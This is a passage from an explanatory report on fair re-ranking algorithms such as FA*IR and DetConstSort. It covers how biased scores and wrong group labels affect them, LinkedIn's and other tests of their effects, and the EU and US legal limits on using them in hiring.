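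FA\*IR's greedy choices do not cause this problem, because its minimums are fixed in advance. An adjustable trade-off doesn't guarantee these minimums, so an organization that gives fairness 40% of the weight can't tell candidates how many protected people the first ten places will include.

### Choosing a method

If people will read only one list, once, the guarantee has to hold for that list, which rules out methods that are fair only on average. Lotteries are more attractive when a site answers the same search many times or the people affected accept a public draw. Most of these methods change only the order, so an organization can run several on its past searches and compare who moves up or down before choosing one.

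| Method | What it provides | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR | A minimum for one group in every prefix, with the smallest change to the order | One list from a large pool, with readers who stop at unknown points |
| hyperFA\*IR | The same, with minimums based on the actual pool | Small pools, or selections that cover much of the pool |
| DetConstSort | A minimum share for every group in every prefix | Four or more groups and a promise of proportional shares |
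| Block algorithm | A share in every stretch of the list and a limit on how far anyone falls | Long lists whose top candidates may drop out |
| Score repair | About the same share at every level as in the pool | Scores that understate a whole group, from its best members to its weakest |
| Exposure lottery | Equal or proportional attention, on average | The same search many times over, with good data on attention |
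| Lottery for the worst-off | The minimums in every list, with the expected loss shared out | High-stakes selections where a public draw is acceptable |
| Fair Bubble Sort | Balance over all pairs, without cutoffs | Age, income or another continuous attribute, with readers who use the whole list |
| Greedy or beam search | A good trade-off, but no fixed minimum | Organizations that can state how much quality they would give up |
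| Training-time methods | Fairness as part of the model's training | Organizations that control the model and can retrain it |

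## When scores are biased or group labels are wrong

FA\*IR relies on the order of candidates within each group and on the labels that mark who is protected, but it cannot check either. It can partly correct for scores that are too low for a whole group, but not for scoring errors within a group. Wrong labels can cancel the effect of the minimum or harm the people it is meant to help.

### When scores understate a whole group

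Suppose four men and four women apply for a job. The men's true abilities are 100, 80, 60 and 40 (M1 to M4), and the women's are 90, 70, 50 and 30 (W1 to W4). The employer's score is accurate for men but gives every woman only 40% of her true ability, so W1 scores 36 and ranks below M4. The table compares three rankings. FA\*IR uses a target of 50% women and a single test at α = 0.1.

| Ranking | Order | True ability of the first four, added up |
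|---|---|---|
| Score-based | M1 M2 M3 M4 W1 W2 W3 W4 | 280 |
| FA\*IR | M1 M2 M3 W1 M4 W2 W3 W4 | 330 |
| At least *p·i*, rounded down | M1 W1 M2 W2 M3 W3 M4 W4 | 340 |

The last order is also the true order. The minimum gives the employer better candidates. The employer does not need to know how large the bias is, because multiplying all the women's scores by the same number does not change their order. FA\*IR recovers only most of the loss, because its allowance for chance lets men fill the first three places.

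A minimum improves quality only under some conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out these conditions for the Rooney Rule, which requires at least one finalist from an underrepresented group. In their model, both groups have the same distribution of ability, but the committee underrates protected applicants by dividing each one's ability by a fixed factor. The rule changes the outcome only if the committee would otherwise choose no protected finalist, in which case it replaces the weakest finalist with the best protected applicant.

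The simplest case has two finalists and a committee that ranks every protected applicant below everyone else. Ability follows a power law, in which a few people are far better than the rest, as with citations or record sales. The chance that someone's ability is at least *t* is $t^{-(1+\delta)}$, and a smaller δ means more extreme differences. If there are *r* protected applicants for each non-protected one, the rule raises expected quality when

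$$r > \left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1+\delta}$$

When δ = 1, the threshold is one quarter, and the second-best non-protected applicant is worth half as much as the best, on average. With 30 protected applicants for every 100 others, the best protected applicant is worth 55% as much as the best non-protected one, so the rule raises quality. With 20, that falls to 45%, and the rule lowers quality.

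A milder bias weakens the case for the rule, because the committee is more often right to pass over the protected applicant. Under the full formula with δ = 1 and equally large groups, the rule helps only if the committee undervalues protected applicants by a factor of more than about 1.85. With 30 protected applicants for every 100 others, that threshold rises to about nine. The rule does better with more finalists, and also when ability has an upper limit. In that case, with two finalists, equally large groups and enough applicants, it helps under almost any form of bias.

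Kleinberg and Raghavan also use the model to estimate bias from past decisions. Suppose an employer hires one person a year from two equally large groups and chooses a protected applicant twice in ten years. With δ = 1, the most likely bias factor is 2. The estimate assumes that the groups are equally able, so it would count a real difference in ability as bias.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extended the argument to whole rankings. They prove that, whatever the size of the bias, the best list can be recovered by setting the minimum at every prefix to the number of protected candidates in that prefix of the true ranking. Nobody knows these numbers. But if both groups have the same distribution of ability, the true ranking mixes them at random, which is the model that Cartier van Dissel and colleagues use in hyperFA\*IR.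 The expected share of protected candidates in each prefix then equals their share of the pool. For evenly spread abilities, Celis and colleagues prove that a proportional minimum comes close to the best possible quality in long lists.

They tested this with scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They treated the scores as true ability, cut women's scores to a half or a quarter of their value, and ranked the top 100 of 1,000 simulated candidates. A well-chosen minimum for women brought the ranking's true quality close to the optimum, and a wide range of other minimums was better than none. When they left the scores intact, a minimum lowered quality only slightly unless it was very high. The test shows how well the method corrects a bias of exactly the kind it assumes, but not how common that bias is.

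In a second test with a much smaller correction, Celis and colleagues assumed that the exam understated women's ability by just enough to explain the gap in average scores, and then filled 10,000 places. A minimum share for women of between 11% and 19.4% raised the average ability of those admitted, and 15% raised it most. Women made up about 25% of test takers, so a proportional minimum would have lowered average ability, probably because men's scores were more spread out, which puts more men at the very top even when the averages are equal.

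### Errors within a group remain

The proof that minimums can recover the true ranking holds only if each group is already in the right order. Suppose W1 took a career break, and the score penalizes her so heavily that she comes last among the women. The plain minimum then produces M1 W2 M2 W3 M3 W4 M4 W1. The first four have a total ability of 300 instead of 340, and W1, the second-best applicant, is last.

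The method keeps the order within each group, so no target can put W1 above W4. A higher minimum can also make the selection worse. FA\*IR's more lenient table would give the first four places to M1, M2, M3 and W2, with a total of 310, because it does not replace M3 with the weaker W3.

A similar problem arises when a bias affects part of the protected group more than the rest. In the model of Celis and colleagues, biases multiply for people who belong to several groups. If the score gives women 80% of their true value and Black applicants 70%, Black women get 56%. A minimum for women alone moves white women up first. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) argues for constraints on intersections of groups, such as Black women.

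### Scores that are less certain for one group

A score can be right on average for both groups but much less informative about individuals in one of them. Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, describe a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The model has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives each of them a 10% chance. The expected number of qualified applicants is 990 in the majority and 200 in the minority.

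The table shows what happens if staff review the first 600 applications under three rankings. The second guarantees the minority its one-sixth share of the pool, and the third gives qualified people in both groups the same chance of a review.

| Ranking | Minority applicants reviewed | Qualified majority applicants found | Qualified minority applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 0 | 540 (55%) | 0 (0%) |
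| Minimum of one sixth | 100 | 450 (45%) | 10 (5%) |
| Equal chances for the qualified | 387 | 192 (19%) | 39 (19%) |

A proportional minimum gives the minority a sixth of the reviews, but a qualified majority applicant is still nine times as likely to be reviewed as a qualified minority applicant. To give both the same chance and still fill 500 places, the college would have to review about 1,300 applications instead of about 560.

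Rastogi and Joachims produce the third kind of ranking by merging two queues, as FA\*IR does. At each position, their method chooses the candidate who keeps the fraction of each group's qualified people found so far as close to equal as possible. The user does not have to name a protected group or set a target.

They tested FA\*IR on simulated groups of about 30 people each. The scores were close to certain for one group and vague for the other. At every position, they measured the gap between the shares of each group's qualified people found so far, then added up the gaps. The total was 15.4 for the score-based ranking, 13.3 for FA\*IR and 1.1 for their method. When the scores were about equally informative for both groups, the totals were 2.6, 3.0 and 1.0, in the same order. Their method minimizes this gap, so its lead is expected, but the test shows that FA\*IR corrects little of this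 kind of unfairness.

The method needs more information than FA\*IR. Its probabilities must be accurate within each group, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of being qualified are qualified, and reviewers must judge everyone correctly. Like FA\*IR, it keeps the original order within each group, so it can't correct errors in that order.

Greater uncertainty about one group's scores does not always justify equal selection rates. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models scores that are unbiased but noisier for one group. In this model, equal selection rates can lower the quality of a small selection if the real difference in quality between the groups outweighs the noise.

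### What one wrong label does

Many organizations do not know their candidates' sex or race, so they guess it from names, addresses or photographs. A candidate wrongly guessed to be protected still counts toward the minimum.

In the earlier list a b c d e P1 f g P2 P3, FA\*IR moves P1, P2 and P3 up to positions 4, 7 and 9. If the software labels b, a man in second place, as a woman, the first four places appear to include one woman, the first seven two, and the first nine three. The list then passes the test, so FA\*IR changes nothing, and this one wrong label leaves all three women in their original positions of 6, 9 and 10.

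The opposite error is worse for the mislabeled person. If the software labels P1 as a man, FA\*IR moves P2 to position 4 and P3 to position 7, and P1 falls from sixth place to eighth. P1 is the highest-scoring woman but now ranks below the other two, so the women are no longer in order of score, even though each labeled group still is.

Labeling errors affect small groups most. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time for everyone, and 10% of candidates are protected. Of every 100 people, it correctly labels nine as protected and wrongly labels nine others as protected, so half of its "protected" labels are wrong. If only 5% of the highest-scoring candidates are protected, about two thirds of the "protected" labels among them are wrong, and the people with those labels are the first to count toward the minimum.

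### Re-ranking with guessed labels

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested DetConstSort, one of LinkedIn's algorithms, with labels from five tools. Three predict ethnicity from names, one predicts gender from names, and one predicts both from photographs. When the researchers checked the tools against voter records and a set of labeled faces, they found that the tools often labeled members of minorities as white and that the photograph tool often labeled women as men.

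They then re-ranked 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. These people had stated their own gender, and three online workers judged each person's race from a photograph. They compared the original lists, lists re-ranked with these labels, and lists re-ranked with the tools' guesses.

For the chess players, guessed labels gave much less balanced lists than the reference labels, and one combination of tools did worse than no re-ranking. That combination labeled 15 white and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men as white. Hispanic men had a smaller share of the top places than in the original list. The tools also labeled some high-scoring Asian men as women, so the algorithm moved actual women up less.

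Among the founders, all five people whom the tools labeled as Hispanic men were white or Asian. One tool also missed three high-scoring Black men, and the algorithm moved two low-scoring Black men to very high positions to compensate. The results for the equestrians were better overall, but some white women rose sharply in the ranking because a tool had labeled them as Asian men.

NDCG was about equally high whether or not the re-ranking achieved its purpose, so it did not reveal failures. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using guessed labels unless they are extremely accurate. They did not test FA\*IR, but it counts labels in the same way, so the same errors would affect it.

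### Using probabilities instead of labels

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, avoid firm labels. Each person has a probability of belonging to each group, and the method limits the expected number of members in every prefix. Ten people who each have a 60% chance of being women count as six women, whereas a tool that picks the likelier label would count ten. For each group, the condition is

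$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} q_j \le U_i\,(1 + s_i)$$

Here $q_j$ is the probability that the person in position $j$ belongs to the group, $U_i$ is the cap on the number of group members in the first $i$ positions, and $s_i$ is a tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because the real counts remain uncertain. If everyone has a 50% chance of belonging to either group, the first two people belong to the same group half the time, however the list is ordered. As lists get longer, chance matters less, and the tolerance shrinks roughly with the square root of the position. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can do much better than this. But for a list of 25, the tolerance in their proof is many times the cap itself, so the guarantee doesn't constrain the ranking. In their tests, they used a far smaller tolerance, about 1.4% at position 25.

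Those tests filled 25 places from pools of 500 candidates and scored the balance between groups from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. In simulated data, 40% of minority labels and 10% of majority labels were wrong. The probability method scored 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the ranking's quality. Leaving the ranking unchanged scored 0.75, while three earlier methods that used labels, including LinkedIn's DetGreedy, scored at most 0.68 under strict limits.

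On image search results for occupations, the method scored 0.81 and the three earlier ones at most 0.77. On the chess data, with four groups by race and sex, it scored 0.67 and the earlier ones about 0.61. It scored higher even though the estimated probabilities of group membership were inaccurate. Of the chess players given more than a 75% chance of being non-white men, only 31% were.

In this chess test, every method did better than no re-ranking, unlike in the study by Ghosh and colleagues. Different targets probably explain much of this. Mehrotra and Vishnoi aimed to give each group a quarter of the places, although 82% of the players were white, so even re-ranking with poor labels brought the list closer to the target. Ghosh and colleagues aimed for each group's actual share, and for a small group a few errors can outweigh the whole adjustment.

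Ghosh and colleagues also object that methods based on probabilities are fair only on average over many lists, which may not be acceptable in hiring. These methods also need roughly accurate probabilities, but a tool's error rate for a particular pool of applicants is hard to know.

Another approach does not need labels for the protected characteristic. *Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (2024) found that adding noise to a re-ranked list can improve its balance on a characteristic the algorithm did not use. The researchers re-ranked people by age and sex and checked the balance by housing status. However, random changes cannot guarantee any group a minimum share, and they disturb the order within each group.

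### Missing labels and false claims

Researchers often drop people whose group they cannot determine. Ghosh and colleagues removed 2% to 6% of each list because the online workers did not agree on the person's race. In a test on citation counts, Celis and colleagues guessed authors' gender from first names and dropped about a third of those with a usable name because the name was not clearly male or female. Neither study had a category for non-binary people.

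An employer cannot drop applicants in this way. FA\*IR accepts only two labels, and most programs treat anyone not marked as protected as non-protected. A woman who declines to state her sex is then treated like P1 above and may rank below women with lower scores. The probability method could count her as a fraction of a woman, based on women's share of the pool. This avoids a definite wrong label but still gives her less weight than if she had answered.

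Asking people directly for their group gives them a reason to lie, because a protected label can raise them several places. If e, in fifth place, falsely claims to be protected, FA\*IR moves e up to fourth, whereas an honest answer would have dropped e to sixth. The false claim also satisfies the minimum, so P1, P2 and P3 stay where they were.

There is little evidence on how often people lie about their group. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports anecdotes from organizers of citizens' panels, who choose members by lottery with places set aside for different groups. According to the organizers, people who lie usually claim to belong to a more marginalized group, especially one that is hard to verify, and they tend to act alone. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's model does not cover such claims because it assumes that errors are random and independent.

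### Lists ranked by language models

An employer could also apply FA\*IR to applicants ranked by a language model, since such rankings can be biased. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) found that GPT-4o treated men and women almost equally, but that the selection rate for the least favored racial group was 77% of the rate for the most favored. Requiring a minimum share of women would not have addressed this racial gap.

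Removing names from résumés does not eliminate bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested language models on anonymized résumés that still contained subtle cultural clues. When the models compared résumés directly, those associated with Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3, while those associated with Indian candidates averaged about 6.6. The models can thus disadvantage a group even when the employer has no record of who belongs to it, and FA\*IR cannot correct this without group labels.

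Clues of this kind also make errors within a group likely, because some members' résumés contain more of them than others'.

Changing the model's input can address this more directly. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) trained a résumé scorer on biased scores but removed gender information from the text. Men and women then had almost equal shares of the top 500, and the scorer also found more of the suitable candidates.

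So far, direct tests of re-ranking methods alongside language models have used documents rather than applicants. *Modeling Ranking Properties with In-Context Learning* (2025) compares FA\*IR with a language model that learns from examples of fair rankings. The researchers tuned FA\*IR's target share and significance level on the data, whereas an employer would normally commit to a target. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) compares language models that reorder the top 500 search results and finds that models that reason before answering are not clearly fairer.

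## Use in hiring: measured effects and legal limits

The best evidence from real recruiting comes from LinkedIn, which tested DetGreedy on its recruiters in 2018. The lists became much more balanced, but LinkedIn did not report whether more women got jobs. In an experiment where participants acted as employers, re-ranking modestly raised the number of women chosen. The EU and the US both restrict employers who move applicants up because of their group, and US agencies have been much stricter since 2025.

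### LinkedIn's live test

LinkedIn's system ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or reply to a recruiter. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), the system ended up referring more men than women because men often pursue new jobs more aggressively.

Geyik and colleagues ran their test for three weeks with hundreds of thousands of users of LinkedIn Recruiter. A random half saw lists that DetGreedy had re-ranked by gender, and the rest saw the usual order. The target for each search was the gender mix of everyone who matched the recruiter's criteria. LinkedIn announced that each page of results would show this mix (Recruiter, *LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products*, 2018).

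The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. A search counts as representative if both genders meet LinkedIn's plain minimum, *p·i* rounded down, at every position. DetGreedy enforces this rule, so the 95% mainly confirms that the software worked. Only one in 32 lists made by ten fair coin tosses meets the rule for both genders, so the searches that failed it before the change were not necessarily biased.

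The second measure, MinSkew@100, shows how far the worse-off group falls below its target in the first 100 places. For any number of places *k*, the formula is

$$\text{MinSkew@}k = \min_{g}\, \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the first } k \text{ places}}{\text{target share of group } g}\right)$$

A value of zero means that every group has exactly its target share. The measure can't be positive, because if one group is above its target, another must be below. The average rose from −0.259 to −0.011, so the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. If the target were 40 women in the first 100 places, the number of women would rise from about 31 to almost 40. Choosing the gender for each place by a coin toss weighted to 40% women would still give an average of about −0.09, so part of the original gap may be chance.

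The starting point may also have been worse than it looks. In a worked example, Geyik and colleagues give −0.3 as the value for a group with half its target share. That is the base-10 logarithm of 0.5, but their formula uses the natural logarithm, which gives −0.69. If LinkedIn also used base 10 in the test, the worse-off gender started at 55% of its target.

The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted both stayed within 1% of their earlier levels, with no statistically significant change. LinkedIn then introduced the re-ranking for all Recruiter users worldwide.

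The message counts suggest that recruiters found the new lists about as useful as the old ones. However, the published results give only total messages, which can't show whether more women heard from recruiters. A recruiter who always writes to 20 people sends 20 messages whether they go to women or men. The results also don't report hires by gender.

### Whether LinkedIn still does this

LinkedIn's more recent documents leave this unclear. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) separates two goals. The first is for AI models to give equally qualified people similar scores, and corrections to the models must not involve affirmative action. The second is to make outcomes more equal, which the paper treats as a matter of product design. It puts representative re-ranking in this second category and describes the 2018 system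 as prior work. One reason for the separation is that the law may change, and a preference built into a model would be hard to update to match.

Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, states in a profiling report to the EU that as of January 6, 2024, LinkedIn may infer a member's likely gender and age from profile data. The report's table of profiling techniques does not mention representative search results.

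For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), Behzad, Devic and colleagues collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025, and inferred gender mainly from first names. In nearly every search where they could compare the top results with the whole pool, women were under-represented in the first 25 places. The gap had mostly disappeared by about position 75. At 25, 50, 75 and 100 places, MinSkew was significantly worse than the −0.011 LinkedIn had reported.

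The researchers conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts results by group, because the gap narrows lower in the list. This is weak evidence, since the gap would narrow even without any adjustment. Six of the eight pools with the most complete data had fewer than 200 candidates. In a pool of 150, the first 100 places include two thirds of the candidates, so the share of women there can't be far from their share of the pool.

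The gap at the top is evidence that LinkedIn no longer runs the original system unchanged. With the same candidates and labels, DetGreedy would never leave women more than one place short in the first 25. But the researchers used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product that hides people outside the user's extended network, so LinkedIn may have balanced a larger pool than they saw.

Behzad and colleagues also repeated searches over five days and found that women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 about seven percentage points more often than men. Individual women can therefore stay visible for less time than individual men even when the list is balanced every day.

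### Whether employers choose differently

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether a fairer list changes whom employers pick. They recruited 1,079 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to act as employers. Each participant saw a list of ten candidates for each of three jobs (moving help, event staffing and shopping) and picked four from each list in order of preference.

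The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. They showed the number of completed jobs, the share of positive reviews and a reliability score. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. The researchers gave all the candidates common white names to keep race out of the comparison.

Participants saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, in random order or in a re-ranked order with a target of 42% women. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women, who made up 30% of every list.

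| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: re-ranked | All four: TaskRabbit | All four: random | All four: re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking had a large effect on the first choice but raised women's share of all four choices by only 2.5 to 5 points. For an employer with one job to fill, the effect on the first choice matters more. Random order produced between half and two thirds of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from no longer ranking most women near the bottom.

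The effect also depended on the candidates' profiles. It was largest in a set where women ranked last but had profiles similar to the men's. Women's share of the four choices for moving help rose from 11.9% to 21.6% in that set. It rose only from 16.5% to 18.4% in another set, where the men had completed far more jobs. In the third set, the women had slightly better profiles and already received nearly half the choices, so there was little for re-ranking to correct. Their share of the choices for event staffing fell from 49.2% to 46.9%.

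Sühr and colleagues showed other participants the same lists with the genders swapped, to separate the effect of gender from that of the profiles. In the re-ranked lists for moving help, men in the minority received 30.9% of the choices, compared with 28.5% for women with the same profiles and positions. For event staffing and shopping, women did better than men by about four to five percentage points. Participants apparently had ideas about which jobs suit men or women, and re-ranking did not remove them.

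Some participants also tried to balance their choices themselves. In a sample of written explanations, about 12% described aiming for equal numbers of men and women. Others favored one gender for one job, then favored the other for the next to compensate. Depending on the job, about 60% to 67% reported that gender played no part in their choices.

The overall difference between TaskRabbit's order and the re-ranked order was statistically significant. The differences between jobs and sets of profiles are less certain, because they come partly from exploratory analysis. The participants were not professional recruiters, and they were choosing people for odd jobs with little at stake. The design may understate the effect of ranking, because all ten candidates fit on one screen, whereas a real recruiter may never reach the second page.

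FA\*IR would probably have had a smaller effect than the re-ranking in the experiment, which put women at positions 2, 4 and 6. DetGreedy's published rules would have put them at positions 3, 5 and 8, because the men had higher scores. With a target of 42% and a single test at α = 0.1, FA\*IR would have left one of the three lists unchanged, with women at positions 4, 7 and 10, and put the women in the other two at positions 5, 8 and 10.

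### Where a target share can come from in law

A law can supply the target share, but most legal mandates concern who ends up in an organization and don't automatically allow it to reorder applicants.

The EU's directive on women on company boards, Directive 2022/2381, gave large listed companies until June 30, 2026, to have the under-represented sex in at least 40% of non-executive director positions, or 33% of all director positions. A company below the target must compare candidates' qualifications using clear criteria set in advance, including when it draws up a shortlist. It must give preference to the under-represented sex, but only between equally qualified candidates, and an objective assessment of the individuals can justify an exception. Rejected candidates can ask for the criteria and the comparison.

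FA\*IR would be a poor tool for this task. A board with ten non-executive directors needs four from the under-represented sex, but a 40% target in FA\*IR guarantees only two in the first ten places. To meet even that minimum, the method may place someone ahead of a better-qualified candidate, which the directive does not allow.

Disability law imposes stronger mandates. Germany requires employers with at least 20 jobs to fill 5% of them with severely disabled people or pay a levy, and France has a similar rule with a 6% target.

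### Positive action in the EU

EU law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring but allows positive action, meaning specific advantages for an under-represented sex. The Court of Justice set the limits in four cases about public-sector jobs:

| Case | Rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Bremen automatically preferred equally qualified women where women held fewer than half the posts | Unlawful |
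| *Marschall* (1997) | North Rhine-Westphalia did the same, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favor | Lawful, if each man receives an objective individual assessment |
| *Badeck* (2000) | Among other measures, Hesse guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where women were under-represented | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Sweden preferred a sufficiently qualified woman for certain professorships over a better-qualified man, unless the gap was too large | Unlawful |

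None of these cases involved an algorithm, but they suggest that the stage of hiring at which a preference applies matters. If the first ten people on a re-ranked list get the jobs, FA\*IR has both features that the Court rejected. It is automatic, like the rule in *Kalanke*, and it can prefer someone with a lower score, like the rule in *Abrahamsson*.

The legal case for re-ranking is stronger when the list only determines whom a recruiter considers. In *Badeck*, the Court accepted guaranteed interviews because they gave qualified women an additional opportunity without deciding who got the job. An employer could argue that a re-ranked list does the same, provided everyone on it meets the job's requirements. The employer could add that a small difference in score doesn't prove a difference in qualifications.

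A man who misses an interview because of the re-ranking could reply that he has lost the job just as he would have if the employer had rejected him at the final stage. He could also argue that FA\*IR uses only his group and his rank, while *Marschall* requires the employer to assess him individually. The employer could let a recruiter move people back to their original positions for good reasons, but the list might then no longer meet the minimum share.

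A more cautious employer could reorder only people it considers equally qualified. FA\*IR already puts the protected candidate first in a tie, and the employer could extend this rule by treating scores within a ten-point band as tied. But this may not be enough to meet the minimum share. In the earlier example with scores from 30 to 98, no protected candidate shares a band with a non-protected one, so the ranking would not change.

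### Title VII in the US

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It protects men as well as women, and white applicants as well as Black applicants. It also prohibits employers from classifying applicants by these characteristics in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities.

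Congress added a more specific ban in 1991. When selecting or referring applicants, employers may not adjust test scores by group, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment tests. The ban was aimed mainly at race norming, in which public employment offices compared each applicant only with others of the same race. The quantile-based score repair described earlier works in much the same way, so an employer who used it to adjust hiring test scores by race or sex would almost certainly break this rule.

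FA\*IR does not change the scores, but it can have the same effect as separate cutoffs. In the example with seven interviews, P2 gets an interview with 35 points while f, with 45, does not. If the scores come from a skills test, f's lawyer could argue that the employer altered the results. If they come from a search engine that estimates who will answer a message, the employer could reply that there was no test, but it would still have to defend itself against the general ban on discrimination.

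A possible defense comes from two Supreme Court decisions that allowed voluntary affirmative action. In *Weber* (1979), a company and a union reserved half the places in a training program for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. In *Johnson* (1987), a county agency treated sex as one factor among several when it promoted a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. Both plans addressed a clear imbalance in jobs that had traditionally excluded the group, and did not unnecessarily harm other workers.

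FA\*IR only partly fits this defense. The target can match the share of qualified people, the method changes nothing when a list already meets the minimum, and most places stay open to everyone. But it uses only a person's group and rank, an employer may run it indefinitely, and it applies to every search, including those for jobs that never excluded women.

Jason Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, argues that existing precedents leave room for some group-aware algorithms. Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that removing bias from a model does not necessarily count as preferential treatment, even if the developer considers race. Her argument fits changes to a flawed model better than it fits FA\*IR, which leaves the model as it is and moves particular candidates up or down the ranking because of their group.

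Opponents of re-ranking can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful. The Court still allowed employers to consider fairness to all groups while designing a test.

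### How the US position has changed since 2023

In 2023, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling did not concern Title VII, but opponents of hiring preferences now cite its reasoning. In *Ames* (2025), the Court unanimously held that members of majority groups do not need extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim. Neither decision overruled *Weber* or *Johnson*.

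The executive branch has gone further than the courts. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a 1965 order that had led federal contractors to set hiring goals for women and minorities, which removed one official source of target shares. In March 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, warned that the law also covers selection for interview lists. In July 2025, the Justice Department told organizations with federal funding that requiring a minimum number of candidates from particular racial groups on such lists is unlawful. FA\*IR would impose such a minimum if the protected group were defined by race. The two agencies' documents state their views and do not bind courts.

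In 2026, the Justice Department accused the EEOC of breaking civil rights law with guidelines that effectively pushed employers to consider race (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*). In June, the EEOC was moving to rescind a rule that had hindered claims by white men, according to Covert (2026) in *Trump Admin Wants to Make It Easier for White Men to Sue*. The rule is probably the EEOC's 1979 guidance on affirmative action, which protects employers who relied on it in good faith.

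On September 29, 2026, the EEOC sued Harvard for records of its faculty hiring. The agency is investigating a charge that the university discriminated against white, male, Asian and straight applicants, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Sues Harvard for Diversity-Related Hiring Records* (2026). No court has decided whether Harvard discriminated.

Littler's *What does the EEOC's increased focus on DEI mean for employers?* describes the new priority as a reversal of the old guidance. But the government still files few lawsuits. Littler counted about 97 EEOC suits over substantive issues of any kind in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, similar to the year before, plus at least a dozen to enforce subpoenas. Applicants can also sue on their own.

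As of late 2026, a US employer that uses FA\*IR to guarantee interviews by race or sex takes a serious legal risk. The method's transparency helps an organization explain its decisions, but it also makes a rejected applicant's claim easy to prove in court, because anyone with the original scores, the group labels and the minimum table can work out exactly who lost an interview because of their group.

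A job site's legal position is less certain because it doesn't hire anyone itself. Title VII also covers employment agencies, which may not refer people for jobs on the basis of race or sex. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about alleged bias in Workday's hiring software, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the company was not an employment agency but could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. A site that re-ranks candidates for employers could face the same argument.

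### Safer uses

Employers can use the table of minimums to test a ranking without reordering it. If the number of women repeatedly falls below the minimum, the employer can check whether the score penalizes career breaks or rewards something irrelevant to the job, and correct this for future searches. It can also advertise more widely to change the applicant pool. These steps apply the same rules to every applicant, so in the EU and the US they carry much less legal risk than re-ranking.

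The legal risk of a minimum share also depends on which group it protects. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, people without disabilities cannot sue because an employer favored disabled applicants. Federal age discrimination law protects workers aged 40 and over, and in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) the Supreme Court ruled that employers may favor older workers over younger ones. A minimum for disabled applicants or people over 60 is therefore much easier to defend than one for women or Black applicants, although some state laws also protect younger workers. One of FA\*IR's original tests, on loan data, set a minimum for people under 25. An employer that used such a minimum in hiring would be open to claims from applicants over 40.
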